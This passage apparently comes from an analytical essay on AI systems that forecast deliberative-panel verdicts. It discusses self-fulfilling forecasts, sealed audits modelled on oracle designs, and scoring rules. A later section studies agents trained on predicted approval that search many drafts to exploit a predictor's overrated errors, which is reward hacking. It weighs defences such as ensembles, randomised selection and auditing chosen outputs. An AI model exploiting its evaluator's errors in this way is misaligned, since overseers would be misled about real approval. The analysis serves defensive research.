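p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

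The second term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper announces it. An announcement of 0.1 reassures readers and they leave their money in the bank, while 0.9 leads most of them to withdraw it. Repeatedly correcting a forecast near 0.6 moves it further away, because announcing 0.7 makes the actual probability about 0.72 and announcing 0.5 makes it about 0.48. A panel could behave similarly if its undecided members joined whichever side the forecast favoured, and whoever chose among the correct forecasts would then be choosing the verdict.

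Proper scoring rules also stop rewarding honesty when the forecast influences the outcome. In the Canadian example, the self-consistent forecast of 0.90 has an expected Brier score of 0.09. A forecast of 1 would raise the chance of a majority to 0.94 and have an expected score of 0.06. It is less accurate but scores better because it makes the outcome more certain. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, other scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to a self-consistent one. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, as in the fraud question, which has five possible answers.

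Sealing the forecast removes the problem during an audit. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a question-answering AI system around a similar idea. People usually read the system's answer, but occasionally, at random, an automatic process hides it from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the system. Since only hidden answers earn a reward, the system does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

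In one test, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company's profit was a fixed number if nobody saw the prediction. When the prediction was public, the profit became 70 percent of that number plus 60 percent of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden but not when they were public.

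Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer describes a situation in which nobody reads it, so it does not describe the situation of someone who does. This is a serious problem for a founder asking whether her company will succeed after investors have seen the forecast. It matters less for a mini-public, because the aim is to learn what citizens would conclude from the evidence and the discussion, and a panel that copied the forecast could not serve as a check on it.

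Heitzig proposes reporting a range instead. In simple cases, it runs from the probability if no forecast is announced to the value reached by repeatedly announcing and correcting the forecast. For the Canadian panel, the range is 84 to 90 percent. A fixed rule determines both ends, so the predictor cannot choose among self-fulfilling answers.

Sealing has to cover every predictor that answers the question, because a forecast published by one company may influence the panel even if a competitor seals its own. Forecasts can also affect later panels through the news. If the organisers publish the 475 forecasts they didn't audit, people may come to believe that most Canadians want agents to report fraud, and the next panel will include some of those people. To test for this effect, the organisers could keep a random share of forecasts private and check whether later verdicts are closer to the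 published forecasts than to the private ones.

Some forecasts are useful because they lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that help them avoid those risks. If a company drops a plan because of a forecast that 80 percent of a panel would reject it, that forecast may have been useful, but it can't count as a successful audit because no panel has voted.

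### Agents that optimise for predicted approval

A company might train an AI agent to write policies for handling suspected fraud, and reward it based on the predictor's forecast of support for each policy. Suppose the agent writes many drafts that would each get 50 percent support from a panel, and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the agent keeps the draft with the highest forecast, that forecast will average about 59 percent with ten drafts, 69 percent with a thousand, and 79 percent with a million, although real support is still 50 percent.

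Random audits would correctly report that the predictor's average error is zero. The agent's choice is not random, however, and it favours the drafts that the predictor overrates most. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on this effect. If errors have a standard deviation of σ and follow a bell curve, the best of K candidates is overrated on average by no more than

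σ√(2 log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. For a thousand drafts and σ = 6, the limit is about 22 points. The effect grows slowly with the number of drafts, but an AI agent can write a great many.

Rare large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the predictor overrates one draft in a thousand by 40 points. Twenty-five random audits would miss it 97.5 percent of the time, but an agent that writes a thousand drafts has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one such draft. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough, the measure and the real goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so choosing a higher-scoring one tends to make the result worse.

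The closest existing evidence comes from *reward models*, which predict people's preferences and which companies use to train chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that as training kept raising the predicted score, the score on a separate standard first rose and then fell. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward models with similar measured accuracy and found a clear fall with some and almost none with others. An audit that measures only accuracy on ordinary questions could therefore give the same grade to a safe predictor and an easily exploited one.

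A company could average several predictors, so that most of them would have to overrate a draft for its average score to be too high. This works if the predictors make different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the best of a thousand drafts is still overrated by about 16 points with five predictors and about 15 with a hundred, compared with 19 with one. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the predictors can't be detected from their scores alone, however closely they agree.

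Searching less hard also helps. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for stopping training before the real result starts to get worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if the average error on a set of actions is known to be low, an action picked at random from that set is unlikely to have a large error. The agent could choose at random from the top-rated tenth of its thousand drafts. The chosen draft would be overrated by about 10.5 points on average instead of 19, and if one of those hundred drafts were disastrously overrated, the chance of picking it would be 1 percent. The company would give up some quality if the drafts really did differ.

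*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that a common precaution in training, keeping a system close to its earlier behaviour, can lead to more exploitation of errors when the system later continues learning and meets unfamiliar inputs.

Hewitt and colleagues advise against using DeliberationBench as a training target. An AI system might move opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll by very different means. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their safety argument, but an agent searching for overrated policies would produce such queries.

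A company that trains an agent on predicted approval should audit the policies the agent chooses as well as a random sample of ordinary ones. If the chosen policies have an average predicted approval of 69 percent but real panels give them an average of 50 percent, a few audits will be enough to expose the gap. The company would then have to correct the predictor, retrain the agent and hold new panels, because the retrained agent may find different mistakes in the predictor.
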